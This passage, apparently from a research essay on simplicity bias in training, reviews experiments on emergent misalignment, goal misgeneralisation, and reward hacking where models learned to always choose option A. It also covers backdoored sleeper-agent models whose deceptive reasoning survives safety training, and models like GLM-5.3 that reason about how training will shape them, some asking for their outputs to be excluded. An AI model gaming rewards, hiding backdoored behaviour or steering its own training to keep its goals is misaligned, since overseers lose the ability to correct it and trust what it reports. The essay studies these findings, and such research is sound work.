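Contrary to one prediction, Nadaf found that the model's persona does not change along flat directions in weight space, where the loss barely rises as the weights move. Flatness therefore does not explain why fine-tuning changes the persona so easily here. In singular learning theory, the loss along a flat direction grows as a higher power than the square of the distance. Nadaf measured an exponent of almost exactly 2 along the persona directions, and a total curvature about seven times that of comparable random directions. The solution could still be efficient, because a small movement in a steep direction can change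 behaviour a great deal.

Nadaf extracted the directions from the original model and set several thresholds in advance, so the removal and injection experiments test the explanation better than fitting it to known results would. They still cover only one model.

Measured rates of emergent misalignment are also less settled than they first appear. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. This reverses the original finding, if the difference is real. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that apparently immediate recovery from misalignment was largely due to the lengths of the training responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested. It is reasonably clear that narrow training can have broad effects, but the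 size of those effects is a poor basis for estimating a prior.

Experiments can also vary what a model learns before fine-tuning while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a dataset of preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The same preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things or for American things, or no wider value. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained one copy of a language model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values.

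After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese data showed the values less strongly, so the fine-tuning contributed to the result.

Ranking the two values by description length from scratch would have predicted the same value for both models. Conditional complexity allows the ranking to differ between them, because each set of documents makes a different explanation easier to specify. Li and colleagues chose the documents to produce a particular value, so the direction of the effect was expected, but they didn't measure description lengths. The experiment therefore supports the claim that what a model has already learned matters, but doesn't establish that training selected the explanation with the fewest bits.

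### CoinRun and the effect of moving the coin

The best-known earlier experiment used a network trained from random weights to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skill in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

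"Go right" seems simpler than "go to the coin", since a program for the first does not need to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that use simpler features, and cited the work on simplicity bias in random networks, but they did not measure the complexity of either goal. They also expected agents to favour proxies that provide more frequent feedback, which would be a different explanation from simplicity.

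The agent's actor and critic learned different proxies from the same games, which makes a single ranking of goals less plausible. The actor chose the agent's moves, and the critic estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor passed through it in all 114 cases and kept going right. The comparison isn't perfect, because the actor and critic had different jobs, but one could not have predicted this difference from a list of goals ordered by length.

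In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour might be simpler than shape for a network that takes pixels as input, but "yellow" and "line" are equally short in English. Again, nobody had measured which feature was simpler for this network.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A little evidence that distinguishes two goals can outweigh a large difference in their prior probabilities. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training levels have a misplaced coin, and each of the 200 halves a Bayesian learner's odds for "go right". Even if "go right"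 began with an advantage of 100 bits, it would lose that advantage after 100 of those levels.

The success is also evidence for some kind of simplicity bias. An agent could have learned to seek the coin in those 200 levels and run right in all the others. Specifying which 200 of the 10,000 levels takes about 1,400 bits, so an argument from program length would correctly rule out that behaviour. Almost any other reasonable measure of simplicity would also rule it out, so we can't tell from the experiment which measure matters.

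Moving the target did not always change the agent's behaviour so quickly. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region in the upper right corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept going to the corner as a proxy for finding the cheese until the region was quite large, although this no longer fitted the training data perfectly. A learner that accepted only rules that fitted perfectly would have abandoned the proxy much sooner.

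Which behaviour training selects depends on the training method as well as the levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several methods while varying the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy. Agents that failed at the true goal tended to do well at the proxy, so incompetence alone does not explain the failures.

Mixing harmless examples into harmful fine-tuning data is a rough parallel for language models, and studies of its effects disagree. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the tests, since longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate of misalignment.

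### Always choosing option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) set up a similar choice for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for choosing the correct answer. A model could earn the reward by solving each problem or by always choosing A. They tested which behaviour the models had learned on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

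Always choosing A is a constant function, so it should be much simpler than solving the problems by any of the measures compared earlier. Many of the models learned it. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. But larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems and rarely used the shortcut.

Mishra and colleagues did not test simplicity or choose a measure of it, so it is an inference that their result counts against a simple ranking. The likely explanation is that a pretrained model can already solve many of the problems. A model that is almost always right earns almost all the reward, so training puts little pressure on it to replace its method with a shorter one. Prior skill can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1-8B was quite accurate and still collapsed. Mishra and colleagues conclude that one has to measure a model's susceptibility during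 training and can't infer it from size or initial accuracy.

Models that learned the shortcut often still did the mathematics. On about 66% of the test problems, an automated judge found that Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. After training with shuffled answers, the rate was about 6%. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, put the first figure at 19%. The model had therefore not learned the shortest program that fits the training data, since that program would choose A without calculating anything. Training rewarded a format that included reasoning, but not the quality of that reasoning, so the model kept much of its earlier ability alongside the new rule.

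The shortcut also spread to other tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 77% of questions about subjects such as biology and logic, up from 27%. On one question with a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it had learned a rule about position rather than a preference for harmful answers. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, two of this model's three training runs still chose A on roughly 84% of the questions about other subjects. The rule of solving every problem fits the whole training history, because every rewarded answer was correct. A rule that solves mathematics problems and chooses A on everything else fits equally well but has a longer description, and these two runs behaved more like that rule outside mathematics.

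### The dispute over *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues first trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and gave some of them written reasoning about deceiving their trainers. They then applied ordinary safety training. A model could satisfy that training either by losing the hidden behaviour or by keeping it and behaving well whenever the trigger was absent.

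Some people had expected training to remove deceptive reasoning as an unnecessary complication. Arguments from program length or running time support this expectation, because a model without the trigger and the deception has less to store and compute. The hidden behaviour disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones. Nobody had specified beforehand how strong the pressure towards simplicity should be at each size. In a large model, the deceptive reasoning might take up so small a share of the parameters that removing it would bring little benefit.

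Hubinger first described the results as disproving the idea that training would naturally remove deceptive reasoning, and later called them strong but not definitive evidence against it. Alex Turner thought they provided only a tiny amount of evidence, because reasoning that researchers train directly into a model may respond to further training very differently from reasoning the model develops to serve some other goal. Turner also thought the success of instruction training, which generalises well to new requests, was more informative.

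Hubinger replied that the evidence included more than the trigger. Some models reasoned deceptively while producing good answers during safety training, and this reasoning persisted. It became more deceptive under adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them.

This reply answers the suggestion that the experiments tested only whether a model forgets an unused trigger, but the difference in origin that worries Turner remains. The experiments show that deceptive reasoning can survive training once a model has it, which weakens the claim that a preference for simplicity will reliably eliminate it. They give little information about how often training would produce such reasoning, because the researchers put it there.

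### Models that reason about their own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes reasoning that researchers at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, found in transcripts of standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. In some transcripts, the model reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account in deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to produce such reasoning.

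GLM-5.3 appeared to think that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals. In their longer account, their best guess is that the habit of reasoning this way grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has reported that one of its own models reasoned elaborately about rewards by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities.

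The GLM-5.3 transcripts came from tests, not training, but OpenAI has found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered the likely effect of training and went ahead with the behaviour anyway. In other cases it wrote requests for its outputs to be excluded from training or given a negative reward.

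These observations suggest another way for training to favour one behaviour over another. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model produces during training. If a model avoids a strategy because it predicts that training on the strategy would change its goals, training will reinforce that strategy less often, even though the strategy's description length and share of weight space at random initialisation have not changed. No simplicity argument predicted the observations, and the researchers were not comparing the complexity of two behaviours.

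Such reasoning might change the outcome of a training run in this way, but neither company has tested this inference. If it does, no prior over random weights describes the effect, because a network with random weights does not reason about its training. A theory could still include the effect by modelling the whole course of training, including how the model's own choices shape the data it is trained on. Højmark and Newman recommend searching the records of training runs for this reasoning and studying how it develops. To find out whether it changes the outcome, researchers would also need to compare otherwise similar runs with and without it.
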